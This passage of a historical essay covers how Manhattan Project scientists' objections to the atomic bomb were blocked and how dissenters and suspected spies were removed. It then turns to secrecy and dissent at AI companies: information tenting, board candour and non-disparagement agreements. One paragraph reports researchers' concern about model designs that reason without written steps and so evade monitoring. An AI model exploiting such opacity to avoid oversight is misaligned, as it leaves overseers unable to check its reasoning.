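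Szilard never submitted the first version of his petition, but rewrote it to attract more support. The final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), is dated 17 July. It asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. The softer wording gained only about ten more signatures than the first version.

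| Petition | Main request | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 3 July | No use in the present phase of the war | 59 |
| Petition of 13 July | Similar to Szilard's | 18 |
| Chicago, 17 July | No use unless Japan refuses published terms | 67 to 70 |
| Oak Ridge, July | Describe and demonstrate the bomb first | At least 67 |

The totals vary because the signatures are spread over many typed sheets. Compton recalled 67 names on the final Chicago petition, the editors of Szilard's papers counted 68, and a later transcription lists 70. Gest, who signed at Oak Ridge as a young chemist, found about 152 signatures on the last three petitions in the table. That is roughly one for every thousand people the project employed at its peak, but most of those people did not know about the bomb.

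### Oak Ridge and Los Alamos

The physicist Eugene Wigner carried the petition from Chicago to Oak Ridge, where scientists wrote their own version. They wanted the government to describe and demonstrate the weapon, and to give Japan time to consider the consequences of refusing to surrender, before using it without restriction. Military authorities stopped the signing, saying the petition was a security risk because it implied that the project had, or nearly had, a usable bomb. By one account, a colonel reprimanded Wigner.

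Szilard's petition said openly that atomic bombs were in the Army's hands. Nobody could petition against using a secret weapon without revealing that it existed, so the officers had a real security reason to stop the document, whatever they thought of its argument. The same reason would have applied to any written objection to using the bomb, even one meant only for carefully chosen readers.

Szilard sent the petition to Edward Teller at Los Alamos, where its circulation depended on him. Many years later, Teller told an interviewer that Oppenheimer had talked him out of circulating it by saying that scientists had no business meddling in politics. He said he was ashamed of having given in. But in his letter at the time, *Edward Teller’s Reply to Szilard’s Request*, Teller wrote that he was not really convinced by the objections. He saw no chance of outlawing any one weapon, and he thought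 that using the bomb in combat might help persuade people that another war would be fatal. He added that if Szilard did convince him, he would quit but would hardly start protesting.

The letter is better evidence of Teller's views in 1945 than an interview in which he had a reputation to repair. The historian Martin Sherwin also found signs that Teller and Oppenheimer had agreed all along. But Teller may have heard Oppenheimer's arguments before he wrote the letter, so it does not rule out Oppenheimer's influence. Gest found no evidence that Oppenheimer formally banned the petition, but one man's decision clearly kept it out of a laboratory whose scientists could otherwise discuss almost anything. Some of them knew about the petition anyway. Lilli Hornig, a chemist there, thought it was a good idea but believed the military had already decided.

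### The Chicago poll

In July Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the director of the Metallurgical Laboratory, to find out what the staff thought. Daniels had extracts from Compton's letter delivered by hand to eight section chiefs, who showed the questions to members of their groups (Daniels 1945, *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*). Each voter put the number of one option in an envelope. About two-thirds of the academic staff he asked took part. Daniels dated the vote Thursday 18 July, but 18 July was a Wednesday, so the vote probably took place on Thursday 12 July, four days before the first test.

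| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the weapon in the most effective military way to bring prompt surrender at minimum cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
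| 4. Demonstrate the weapon publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

People have drawn opposite conclusions from these figures. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the district engineer, added options 1 and 2 and reported in his memoir that 61 per cent favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. In 1960, *U.S. News and World Report* added options 2 and 3 and reported that 72 per cent favoured a demonstration followed by a chance to surrender. Mitchell (2025), in *On July 4, 1945*, wrongly says that more than 80 per cent favoured only a demonstration, when options 2 and 3 both allowed full use afterwards.

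The main difficulty is the phrase "a military demonstration in Japan", which could mean an explosion for Japanese officers to watch or an attack on a military target. Foreign Policy In Focus' *If They'd Listened to the Scientists We Might Not Need to Observe* reproduces the question, which was how any new weapons "should be used in the Japanese war". That wording favoured use. Even so, 85 per cent of voters rejected immediate full use, though 87 per cent chose an option that allowed it eventually. The actual plan was to bomb a city without warning, and only option 1 clearly permitted that. Nichols could count the 69 votes for option 2 as support only by assuming that those voters would accept the destruction of a city as a demonstration.

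The envelopes are also rare evidence of what scientists thought in private. Kuran's theory would predict stronger dissent in a secret ballot than in a signed petition, yet only 19 people chose an option that ruled out military use. The poll had no question about surrender terms, so we can't tell from it how many would have supported Szilard's final text. Nothing in the results suggests that a large group of outright opponents was afraid to sign.

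### From Chicago to a secret file

Szilard wanted the petition to go straight to the President. His colleagues pressed him to use official channels, and Groves insisted on them. According to Gest, Szilard gave the papers to Compton on 19 July and asked that a sealed envelope among them be opened only by someone authorised to open the President's mail. Compton passed the papers to Nichols, who sent them to Groves on 25 July. On the same day, the Army's acting chief of staff ordered the Air Forces to drop the first bomb as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August. Groves's office delivered the papers to Stimson's office on 1 August, five days before the attack on Hiroshima.

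Nichols recommended sending the petition and the accompanying papers to the President "with the proper comments". He thought this would make it easier to control scientists with political ideas about the weapon and to confine them to proper channels, where they would not endanger security. His own comment was that the papers generally supported the existing plans, and he cited the poll as evidence. The signers would have rejected this account of their petition.

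Groves kept the papers for another week before they moved on. Gest thinks he wanted to make sure that scientists could not influence Truman. The delay fits that explanation, though Nichols did not ask for a delay in his letter.

The petition stopped in Stimson's office, where his assistant George Harrison put it in the secret file. Stimson had returned from the Potsdam conference on 30 July, though some accounts say the petition stopped there because he was still in Europe. Captain Gordon Arneson gave the reasons for not forwarding it in a memorandum of May 1946. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the question and that the scientists had had an adequate opportunity to express their views through the panel. He added that sending the petition to the White House would have served no useful purpose, particularly as the President was abroad.

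Arneson was writing nearly ten months later and may have made the reasoning tidier than it was. He also described the petition as asking that the bomb not be used in the war at all, omitting its condition about surrender terms. His claim about the panel is half true. The panel had passed on the idea of a demonstration, but it did so in June, before the petition existed, and advised against holding one.

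No record shows that Truman ever saw the petition. When Gest examined the file decades later, he found the envelope roughly torn open, with no mark of official receipt. It held a single page with 12 signatures. Unlike Bohr's proposal and the Franck Report, the petition was deliberately blocked by people who knew what it said. They said they wanted to avoid reopening a settled question, which is a common reason for not forwarding a letter and does not require any wish to punish those who signed it.

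Keeping the petition secret after the war is harder to defend. Szilard tried to publish it soon after Hiroshima, but Groves had it reclassified as secret. Szilard recalled receiving a three-page letter explaining why, also stamped secret. The officer who wrote it said he could not know what Groves was thinking, but he assumed that readers might conclude that dissension had slowed the project. If Szilard remembered the letter correctly, the officer could think of no military secret that the petition would reveal. UC San Diego Library's *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), Szilard's own copy, has a July 1957 stamp cancelling its classification, and Gest dates the general release to September 1958.

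Szilard later made fun of his decision to use official channels. In his short story "My Trial as a War Criminal", he offers the petition in his defence, but the prosecutor objects that he should have known better than to send it through Groves's organisation.

### What the scientists did not know

The petitioners were arguing about a military decision with very little military information. They did not know that American forces planned to begin invading Japan in November, that Stalin had promised to join the war, or that American codebreakers were reading messages in which Japan's foreign minister sought Soviet help to end it. Without these facts they could not say how long the government could safely wait or what harm waiting might do. Some of these facts would have helped their case, since an invasion in November left time for a demonstration in August.

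The Chicago scientists had incomplete information even about the bomb itself. Franck's committee expected that a bomb might equal 20,000 tons of TNT in ten years, and doubted that the first ones would be powerful enough to break Japanese resistance. The test five weeks after its report produced an explosion of about 20,000 tons. Scientists at Los Alamos had also been unsure of the figure, but they could follow the calculations. The June 1943 agreement excluded weapons from their exchanges with Chicago.

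On 26 July the United States, Britain and China published surrender terms at Potsdam, and the Japanese government publicly dismissed them. Truman could have argued that this met the petition's main demand, though the signatories could have answered that the terms lacked the detail the petition required, since they did not mention the emperor's future or the atomic bomb.

Officials could fairly say that the petitioners lacked the facts, but so did the panel whose advice officials preferred. Oppenheimer admitted at his security hearing in 1954 that its members "didn't know beans" about the military situation in Japan. They had not known whether Japan could be made to surrender by other means or whether an invasion was really inevitable. They assumed the invasion was inevitable because officials had told them so.

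### Could the objections have changed the decision?

The title of the Foreign Policy In Focus piece suggests that history might have gone differently if officials had listened to the scientists. The historian Barton Bernstein disagrees. In a review that Gest quotes, he wrote that by 1945 "the momentum was too great, the power of assumptions too overwhelming" to change course. Gest agrees with Bernstein, although he signed the petition himself and laments that Truman never received it.

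The treatment of Ralph Bard supports Bernstein. Bard was Under Secretary of the Navy and sat on the Interim Committee, so he had the military knowledge and the access that the petitioners lacked. He objected in writing to the recommendation to attack without warning and resigned on 1 July. He then saw Truman and argued that the naval blockade had made an invasion unnecessary. Truman assured him that he had considered an invasion carefully, and the plans did not change. It's difficult to see why a petition from Chicago chemists and physicists would have done more.

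Truman's statements are less clear. He once called the bomb nothing but another artillery weapon and said the decision was not one "you had to worry about". But he also told his adviser Clark Clifford that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough after so much carnage. Clifford still believed that nobody had ever given Truman the full argument for one. Officials could also change parts of the plan for reasons that were not purely military, as Stimson did when he removed Kyoto from the target list. A different target, or a warning that mentioned the bomb, was therefore a more realistic aim than stopping the attacks.

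Whether the scientists' objections could have changed the outcome depends on what one imagines going differently. If Groves had delivered the petition promptly, Truman would have received advice that his own committee had already rejected, with about 70 signatures from one laboratory, or about 150 counting the other petitions. If the petition had circulated freely in early July, Los Alamos might have added many signatures, or it might have exposed a split among the scientists, since Teller and the panel favoured military use. If scientists at every site had been able to discuss the bomb's use with people like Bard from 1944 onwards, they could have made a better-informed case before the Interim Committee reached its conclusion. This last possibility offers the best chance of a different outcome, but it departs furthest from what happened, so the archive is least useful for judging it.

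More freedom to talk would not necessarily have produced more dissent. Los Alamos had the looser rules, yet most of the organised objections came from Chicago. CERN Courier attributes this to the pace of work. The Chicago scientists had largely solved their main problems and had time to discuss the post-war world, while those at Los Alamos were racing to finish the bomb. Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos, later said ruefully that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he had joined.

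## The Manhattan Project archive: who was removed, and on what grounds

Vannevar Bush argued in 1942 that a scientist under suspicion could be safer inside the project than outside it. Removals are therefore hard to identify in the record. Some people the Army thought dangerous stayed on the payroll, and some who left under suspicion seemed to leave for ordinary reasons.

### How the Army removed people

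The project had its own security force, a detachment of the Army's Counter Intelligence Corps with eleven branch offices from New York to Pasadena. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, its agents worked undercover in laboratories and plants, set up listening posts, and followed people while posing as hotel clerks, painters or gamblers. They investigated breaches of secrecy and allegations of disloyalty or of links to organisations with subversive ideas, so an employee could come under investigation for his politics without having broken any rule.

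Officers who decided against someone could refuse him a clearance or have his employer, usually a university or a contractor, dismiss him. They could also use the draft. Men doing essential war work could normally avoid service if their employers obtained deferments for them, so a scientist without one could quickly be drafted. Reserve officers were even easier to move, since the Army could call them to active duty.

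A board reviewed security cases at the Tennessee site, but none of the men in the wartime cases below had a formal hearing where he could see and answer the evidence.

### The plan to intern Szilard

In October 1942 Arthur Compton tried to move Leo Szilard out of the Chicago laboratory and worried that Szilard might leave the project altogether. Groves responded by drafting a letter for the Secretary of War to send to the Attorney General. *The plot against Leo Szilard* (Wellerstein, 2015) prints the text, dated 28 October. The letter called Szilard an enemy alien, since he came from Hungary, which was at war with the United States. It asked for his internment "for the duration of the war" but did not accuse him of leaking anything.

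The letter was never sent. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Energy Department history, attributes this to a hasty telegram from Compton, who had reached an agreement with Szilard. The plan was serious, however. Szilard's biographer William Lanouette says, in a comment on Wellerstein's article, that Groves recalled going to the Secretary of War's office to have Szilard interned.

Groves had Szilard followed instead. In June 1943 he wrote that the investigation should continue "despite the barrenness of the results". He reasoned that one letter or telephone call every three months would be enough to pass on vital information, which meant that Szilard could not have cleared himself by behaving innocently.

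In July 1945, while Szilard was circulating his petition, Groves asked Lord Cherwell what Szilard had said to him at a meeting in 1943. Dannen (1995) points out in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* that if Szilard had revealed secrets, Groves could have charged him under the Espionage Act. But Cherwell remembered Szilard's security as "good to the point of brusqueness". Szilard had even refused to discuss a point arising from their earlier work at Oxford, because he now worked for the American government.

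Groves claimed in a June 1945 memo that the project had kept Szilard on a large salary "solely for security reasons". Dannen disputes this in another comment on Wellerstein's article, saying that Groves made Szilard choose between giving up his patents and leaving. Groves had less reason to keep Szilard close after the war. According to Lanouette, Groves arranged behind the scenes for Szilard's contract to lapse in the spring of 1946.

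Groves seems to have sincerely believed that Szilard was untrustworthy. But he had no evidence of a leak, and the memo cited Szilard's "uncooperative attitude on security matters" against him. In 1942 Szilard objected to how the project was run, not to the use of the bomb. Groves treated Szilard's criticism of the secrecy rules as a sign that he was likely to break them, although Cherwell's experience suggests that Szilard followed them closely.

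### Lomanitz and the Berkeley union

The Army did have evidence of espionage at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley. In 1943 the laboratory discharged the employees whom agents suspected of passing information to Soviet officials, and the Army drafted those it could.

Giovanni Rossi Lomanitz, a 21-year-old physicist and former student of Oppenheimer's, went into the Army that year. *G. Rossi Lomanitz*, an oral history interview (Mullet, 2001), records that Ernest Lawrence and Oppenheimer both tried to get him a deferment. He had been trying to organise a union at the laboratory. The Nuclear Museum describes the union he joined as Communist-backed and says he took part in Communist Party activity. His friend Joseph Weinberg, whom the Army refused to clear, was regularly meeting Steve Nelson, a party official.

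Security officers had some reason for concern about the union beyond its politics. In August 1943 Oppenheimer told them that a friend of his had been recruited by one of the union's officials to pass information from the laboratory to the Soviet Union. That was a reason to investigate the official, but weak evidence against a young member who wanted better representation at work.

Nobody ever charged Lomanitz with espionage. In 1949 he appeared before the House Un-American Activities Committee, which investigated alleged Communists, and a grand jury indicted him for contempt of Congress. A court acquitted him in 1951, but the case concerned only his conduct before the committee, not the suspicions of 1943. By then he had lost his teaching post at Fisk University. He did menial work for much of the 1950s and, according to the Nuclear Museum, did not get another academic job until 1962.

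### Kamen's deduction and his dinner

Martin Kamen, a chemist who had helped to discover carbon-14, first came under suspicion after he correctly deduced that there was a nuclear reactor at Oak Ridge, which his clearance did not cover. While working there, he had noticed that some radioactive sodium was far more active than a cyclotron could have made it. The Nuclear Museum says that counterintelligence officers began to watch him after he told his superiors. They wrongly believed that someone had leaked the secret to him, and were trying to find out who.

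Back in Berkeley, Kamen, a fine viola player, met two officials from the Soviet consulate through musical friends. One of them wanted help finding an experimental radiation treatment for a colleague with leukaemia, and Kamen put him in touch with a doctor at the laboratory. On 1 July 1944 the officials took Kamen to dinner to thank him. FBI agents watched the meal and reported that he had discussed atomic research. Ten days later the Army ordered Lawrence to dismiss him. Kamen had no hearing or right of appeal, and went to work in a shipyard.

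Accounts of what Kamen did still conflict. The National Counterintelligence Center states as fact that an unnamed Berkeley scientist, whose case closely matches Kamen's, told Soviet officials about reactors, some chemical data and newly arrived British scientists. UC San Diego Library's guide to his archive, *Martin David Kamen Papers*, says that the laboratory expelled him "for unspecified reasons". In the University of California's *Martin David Kamen*, his former colleagues attribute his troubles to secret information that the authorities never revealed.

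The House committee questioned Kamen in 1948, but no charges followed. In 1955, after years without a passport, he won a libel suit against newspapers that had called him an atom spy. He may have said something indiscreet over dinner, but the newspapers had years to find evidence of spying and still could not defend the claim.

### Hiskey's call-up

Clarence Hiskey's departure would have looked to his colleagues much like Lomanitz's, since both were young scientists leaving for the Army. Hiskey was a chemist at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, and his former professors had told Army investigators that he was openly pro-Soviet. *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* (Klehr and Haynes, 2023) reconstructs what happened next from FBI files and Soviet records.

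In 1944 investigators saw Hiskey meet Arthur Adams, a Soviet military intelligence officer living illegally in the United States. They broke into Adams's hotel room and found notes suggesting that he knew about the project. The Army then used Hiskey's reserve commission to call him to active duty and sent him to a base in Canada near the Arctic Circle.

The day after he received the order, Hiskey met Adams again. He then flew to Cleveland, sitting beside an undercover Army investigator, and arranged for another project chemist, John Chapin, to meet Adams. On Hiskey's journey to Canada, a different investigator searched his luggage and found seven pages of top-secret notes on the project, which he should have handed in when he left Chicago. The Army confiscated the luggage, and Hiskey never reported it missing.

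The government never prosecuted Hiskey for espionage, because a wartime trial would have drawn attention to the bomb and much of the best evidence came from illegal searches. Hiskey always denied spying. But in 1942 a Soviet courier had reported that Hiskey told him about a powerful radioactive bomb and said he hoped Moscow knew of it. In 1948 Soviet intelligence complained that its source "Kemp" had been exposed, and Klehr and Haynes argue that only Hiskey fits the description. Their identification is an inference, but the seized notes support it, as does Chapin's later statement that Hiskey and Adams had asked him for atomic secrets.

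### Rotblat's silence

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, arrived at Los Alamos with the British mission in early 1944 and left that December. In a 1985 article, he wrote that he had joined because he feared a German bomb, and had asked to leave when he learned that Germany had given up trying to build one. James Chadwick, the head of the British mission, then showed him an American security file containing the accusation that he planned to return to Britain and parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets.

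Rotblat called most of the file rubbish. He admitted breaking a security rule by visiting an acquaintance in Santa Fe, though he said Chadwick had given permission. He could leave on condition that he did not discuss his reasons, and the agreed explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, thinks Rotblat was also pushed out. Wellerstein (2012) summarises the argument in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*. The French scientists attached to the British effort wanted to return to Paris, where their former chief was a known Communist, and Groves objected. Chadwick could simplify the dispute by removing everyone who was not British from his mission, including Rotblat, who had refused to give up his Polish nationality.

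Both accounts could be true, since Chadwick may have been relieved to lose a man who wanted to go. Rotblat's motives were probably less simple than in the later legend, because after the war he taught nuclear physics to people he knew would work on the British atomic programme. But the Army's accusation cannot be why he asked to leave, because he heard of it only afterwards.

Requiring the departing scientist to keep quiet about his reasons limited dissent more than the accusation against him did. Other scientists at Los Alamos had also joined because they feared a German bomb. They didn't learn that he thought this reason no longer applied, so his resignation could not prompt them to reconsider their own positions.

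### The spies who stayed

While agents were following Szilard, several Soviet spies were working undetected at Los Alamos, including Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British mission; Theodore Hall, a young American physicist; and David Greenglass, an Army machinist. Fuchs remained free until 1950, and the public learned of Hall's role in 1995, when the American government released decoded Soviet messages.

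| Person | Suspicion during the war | What happened | Later finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard | Disloyal and likely to leak | Unsent internment order, surveillance | No evidence of a leak |
| Lomanitz | Communist and union ties | Army drafted him | No espionage charge |
| Kamen | Told Soviet officials secrets | Laboratory dismissed him | No charge, won libel suit |
| Hiskey | Met a Soviet intelligence officer | Army called him up | Almost certainly a spy |
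| Rotblat | Planned to take secrets to the Soviets | Left at his own request | No espionage charge |
| Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass | None that led to action | Stayed in the project | Spies |

Hiskey's case shows that Dannen goes too far in writing that Groves's security measures found none of the real spies and concentrated on dissenters. But loud critics were easy to notice, and a competent spy had good reason to avoid arguing with generals.

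The table also cannot show how often the security force was wrong. Only one of the five suspects was probably a spy, but the Army removed only three of them, since Szilard stayed in the project and Rotblat asked to leave. These men are well known because they were distinguished scientists or because their stories are unusual. Few people have heard of the other employees whom the Chicago laboratory summarily dismissed along with Hiskey. Calculating how many innocent people the Army removed would require a complete list of removals and a reliable finding in each case. The proportion of spies it missed is even harder to estimate, because some may still be unknown.

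Communist ties were evidence of spying, since Fuchs, Greenglass and Hiskey all had them, but they were poor grounds for removing any one person. Suppose 100 of a project's 1,000 scientists have Communist ties, and five of the 1,000 are spies, four of them with such ties. A scientist with ties is then 36 times as likely to be a spy as one without, but dismissing all 100 would remove 96 innocent people and miss one spy.

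### Oppenheimer's hearing

In November 1946 Groves wrote to David Lilienthal, chairman of the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission, that during the war he had cleared some people despite "considerable doubt" about their character, associations and loyalty, because the project needed them. He recommended that Lilienthal consider removing them. Lilienthal replied that Groves had kept many of them long after Hiroshima and so could not have thought them a critical danger. Groves answered that removing people took time.

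Oppenheimer was the most useful of the staff whose reliability was in doubt. Colonel Boris Pash, a security officer, reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the Communist Party, and suggested replacing him or keeping him under close control. Groves overruled Pash in 1943. The Atomic Energy Commission reviewed Oppenheimer's file and cleared him again in 1947.

He then chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Commission. At a meeting in October 1949, the committee advised against an urgent programme to build a hydrogen bomb. It doubted the design and objected to a weapon with no limit on its destructive power. *Atomic Shield*, the official history by Hewlett and Duncan, dates the meeting to 28–30 October. On 31 January 1950, President Truman ordered the work to proceed.

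In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide who had supported the hydrogen bomb, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance the next month. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, had also supported the hydrogen bomb. Its general manager, Kenneth Nichols, who had handled the scientists' petition in 1945, signed the charges. Of the 24 charges, 23 concerned Oppenheimer's Communist associations and what he had told security officers about them. The last concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. He could have given up his post as a consultant, but he chose a hearing.

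Oppenheimer's security hearing lasted from 12 April to 6 May 1954, before a board of three chaired by Gordon Gray. He had lawyers and could call witnesses, far more than Kamen had received. But his lawyers could not see secret documents that the Commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, used to question him. The board had studied the FBI's file with Robb beforehand, and the FBI had been reporting Oppenheimer's conversations with his own lawyers to Strauss.

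The most damaging evidence concerned Haakon Chevalier, the friend whom Oppenheimer had reported in 1943 as a go-between for Soviet intelligence. Oppenheimer had refused to name Chevalier until Groves ordered him to. He now testified that he had invented much of the story, including the claim that Chevalier had approached three people. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* quotes Robb asking whether he had told Pash "a whole fabrication and tissue of lies", and Oppenheimer answering, "Right". Oppenheimer also admitted dining with the Chevaliers in Paris in December 1953.

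Oppenheimer's record on the hydrogen bomb was mixed. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002), an edition of the hearing transcript, includes his statement that he was not sure "the miserable thing" would work but that it would be folly to oppose exploring it. He said that by 1951 the design was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that".

The board found that Oppenheimer was loyal and unusually good at keeping secrets, but two of its three members recommended against restoring his clearance. They thought he had shown serious disregard for the security system, was open to influence, and had been less than candid in his testimony. They also found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "disturbing". They believed the programme would have started sooner with his enthusiastic support, though they did not call his opposition disloyal. Ward Evans, the third member,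 dissented, pointing out that the Commission had known most of the damaging information when it cleared Oppenheimer in 1947.

The Atomic Energy Commission voted four to one to revoke J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance on 29 June 1954 (American Physical Society, *June 29, 1954*), the day before his contract would have expired. The majority based its decision on his character and associations, and said he was entitled to his opinion on the hydrogen bomb.

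In December 2022 the Energy Secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision. She found that the Commission had broken its own rules, and that the evidence suggested its leaders cared less about protecting secrets than about discrediting Oppenheimer in public debates over nuclear weapons. She did not reconsider whether he should have had a clearance.

People who defend the original result can therefore accept her criticism of the procedure. They argue that anyone who lied to security officers about an approach from Soviet intelligence, and went on seeing the man involved, should lose his access. They say wartime need had justified a risk that the government no longer had to take, especially after it learned about Fuchs. Groves testified, "I would not clear Dr. Oppenheimer today", though he was applying his interpretation of the law in force in 1954. Chevalier and another Berkeley academic,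 Gordon Griffiths, later wrote that Oppenheimer had belonged to a secret Communist group there. Oppenheimer always denied having been a party member, so if they were right, he had lied about more than the Chevalier affair.

These are reasonable grounds for refusing someone a clearance, but they explain the timing less well. The Commission had known about Chevalier in 1947, and the Paris dinner took place only weeks before the suspension. Since 1947, a presidential order had tightened the rules, in 1953, and Oppenheimer's advice on the hydrogen bomb had made enemies of the people who brought the case. Their motive was probably mixed, because they would have had a much weaker case if he had not lied but probably would not have brought one at all if he had not given that advice.

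### Objections, politics and real threats

Only Hiskey's removal clearly responded to a real threat. The Army succeeded in separating him from Adams's network and recovering his notes without revealing the project. The actions against Lomanitz and Kamen penalised them for their politics or the people they associated with. Neither man is known to have objected to the bomb, although Lomanitz challenged his employer by organising a union. In Kamen's case, the officers were probably trying to stop a leak and misjudged what they had seen.

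Objections played a larger part in the treatment of Szilard and Oppenheimer. Szilard kept his place on the project during the war partly because Groves feared what he might do outside it. Oppenheimer had completed all four steps of an objection, and the President had overruled him four years before he lost his access. Removing him ended his influence on later decisions and showed other government scientists what might happen to them if they gave unwelcome advice.

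The Army acted against Lomanitz, Kamen and Hiskey in 1943 and 1944, before scientists at Chicago organised against using the bomb, so it cannot have been punishing them for that campaign. Its actions may still have reduced the number of possible objectors, since people with strong political views are often readier to sign petitions. But many American Communists strongly supported the war, and nobody knows how the three men would have voted in the Chicago poll.

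## AI company documents and press reports: who is allowed to know what

Most people at an AI company know what they are building, unlike most workers at Oak Ridge. They may not know how the newest model works, the results of its tests or what managers have decided about it. Press reports about these limits often rely on unnamed staff.

### Staff

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI let employees work only on projects they were specifically cleared for, a practice called "information tenting". The Decoder gives the example of o1, a model OpenAI developed in 2024 under the codename Strawberry. Only colleagues with access could discuss the project with the people working on it. According to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, this rule applied even in shared office space, and one person familiar with the policy complained that "you either had everything or nothing".

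If that complaint is accurate, tenting was more like Los Alamos than the plants. People inside the tent could learn about the whole project and discuss its dangers, but a safety researcher outside it could not ask about them. OpenAI has since refined the policy, so the division may now be less sharp.

Many outlets carried the story, but all were repeating the Financial Times, which relied on unnamed people close to the company (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft*, 2025). OpenAI told the newspaper that it was investing heavily in security. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that the company also denied that it was responding to any specific breach.

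The reported motive was fear of espionage. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reports that the effort began in 2024 and accelerated after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had used distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Tenting would not prevent that, because anyone who uses a public product can collect its answers. It makes more sense as protection against employees who steal information or take ideas to a competitor. None of these reports describes tenting as a response to dissent or identifies an objection that it stopped.

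OpenAI staff could still argue about sensitive designs in 2026, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times. Some safety researchers worried about new architectures (internal model designs) that would let a model reason without writing down its steps, which makes it harder to monitor. One of them, Mikita Balesni, posted an outsider's proposal against such designs in a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, with two dozen members, including OpenAI's chief scientist. He also discussed a similar proposal of his own with a board member and a senior executive. OpenAI dismissed him that autumn for mishandling sensitive information, which he denies, but he had been able to raise his objection with the people in charge despite the company's secrecy rules.

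Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that the company limited how many people knew about each technique for getting more out of the same computing power, so that very few could leak them all. That is the reasoning behind the simple leak model. Other measures at Anthropic protect objects more than ideas, so an engineer who cannot copy a model's weights can still know that the model failed a test. In 2025 the company announced that nobody could access certain model weights without a second person's authorisation, and NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reports that it planned to sweep its offices for hidden devices.

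Limits on publication affect what researchers elsewhere can learn. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting of papers and a six-month embargo on "strategic" work in generative AI. One current employee said that DeepMind had stopped a paper showing Google's Gemini model to be less capable or less safe than its rivals. The newspaper also reported that it had blocked a paper about weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because it feared seeming to retaliate. If both accounts are right, the company was avoiding embarrassment and quarrels more than hiding its own faults, although either aim would keep a safety finding from the public. Meta had been the main American advocate of releasing model weights, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that it would have to be careful about what it released.

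### Boards

Directors have the power to act, so withholding information from them can be enough to prevent an effective objection. OpenAI's directors dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. He returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had removed him, left the board.

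Toner gave her fullest account in May 2024 on the podcast The TED AI Show. She said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other companies. She also said he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

Bret Taylor, the new chair, replied that he was disappointed she kept returning to these issues. He pointed to a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. He and another director, Larry Summers, wrote in The Economist that ChatGPT had begun as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. OpenAI said that Altman's ownership of the fund was temporary and gave him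 no financial interest.

The answer about ChatGPT disputes the importance of Toner's claim but not its truth. Her claim about safety processes is more serious and harder to check, because she published no documents to support it and OpenAI published only a summary of the review. WilmerHale's finding about the board's motives does not settle whether that claim is true. Directors given false information about safety might well dismiss a chief executive for losing their trust, and the summary did attribute the dismissal to a breakdown in trust.

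If Toner is right, the directors did not know these facts because the chief executive decided what to tell the board. Nobody has suggested that a need-to-know rule kept the facts from them, as one kept the atomic bomb from Congress. Better information might not have changed the result, since the directors did act but could not make their decision last.

### People who leave

Former employees are often the outsiders who know most about a company. On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. The agreement also forbade them to mention its existence. Those who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the share in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned over safety, refused and expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

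Altman responded the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published incorporation documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave the company the power to take equity back. His signature is good evidence that he could have known about the provision, but weaker evidence that he had read it. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the agreements, unless both sides had promised not to disparage each other.

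OpenAI never carried out the threat, but that is only weak evidence that the threat was harmless. A threat can work without being carried out, as in the model by Chassang and Padró i Miquel in which frightened staff report nothing. It is not known how many people kept quiet because of the agreement, and some who stayed quiet may have had nothing critical to say.

Anthropic had used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements too. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this in July 2024 and said the company would not enforce the terms against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

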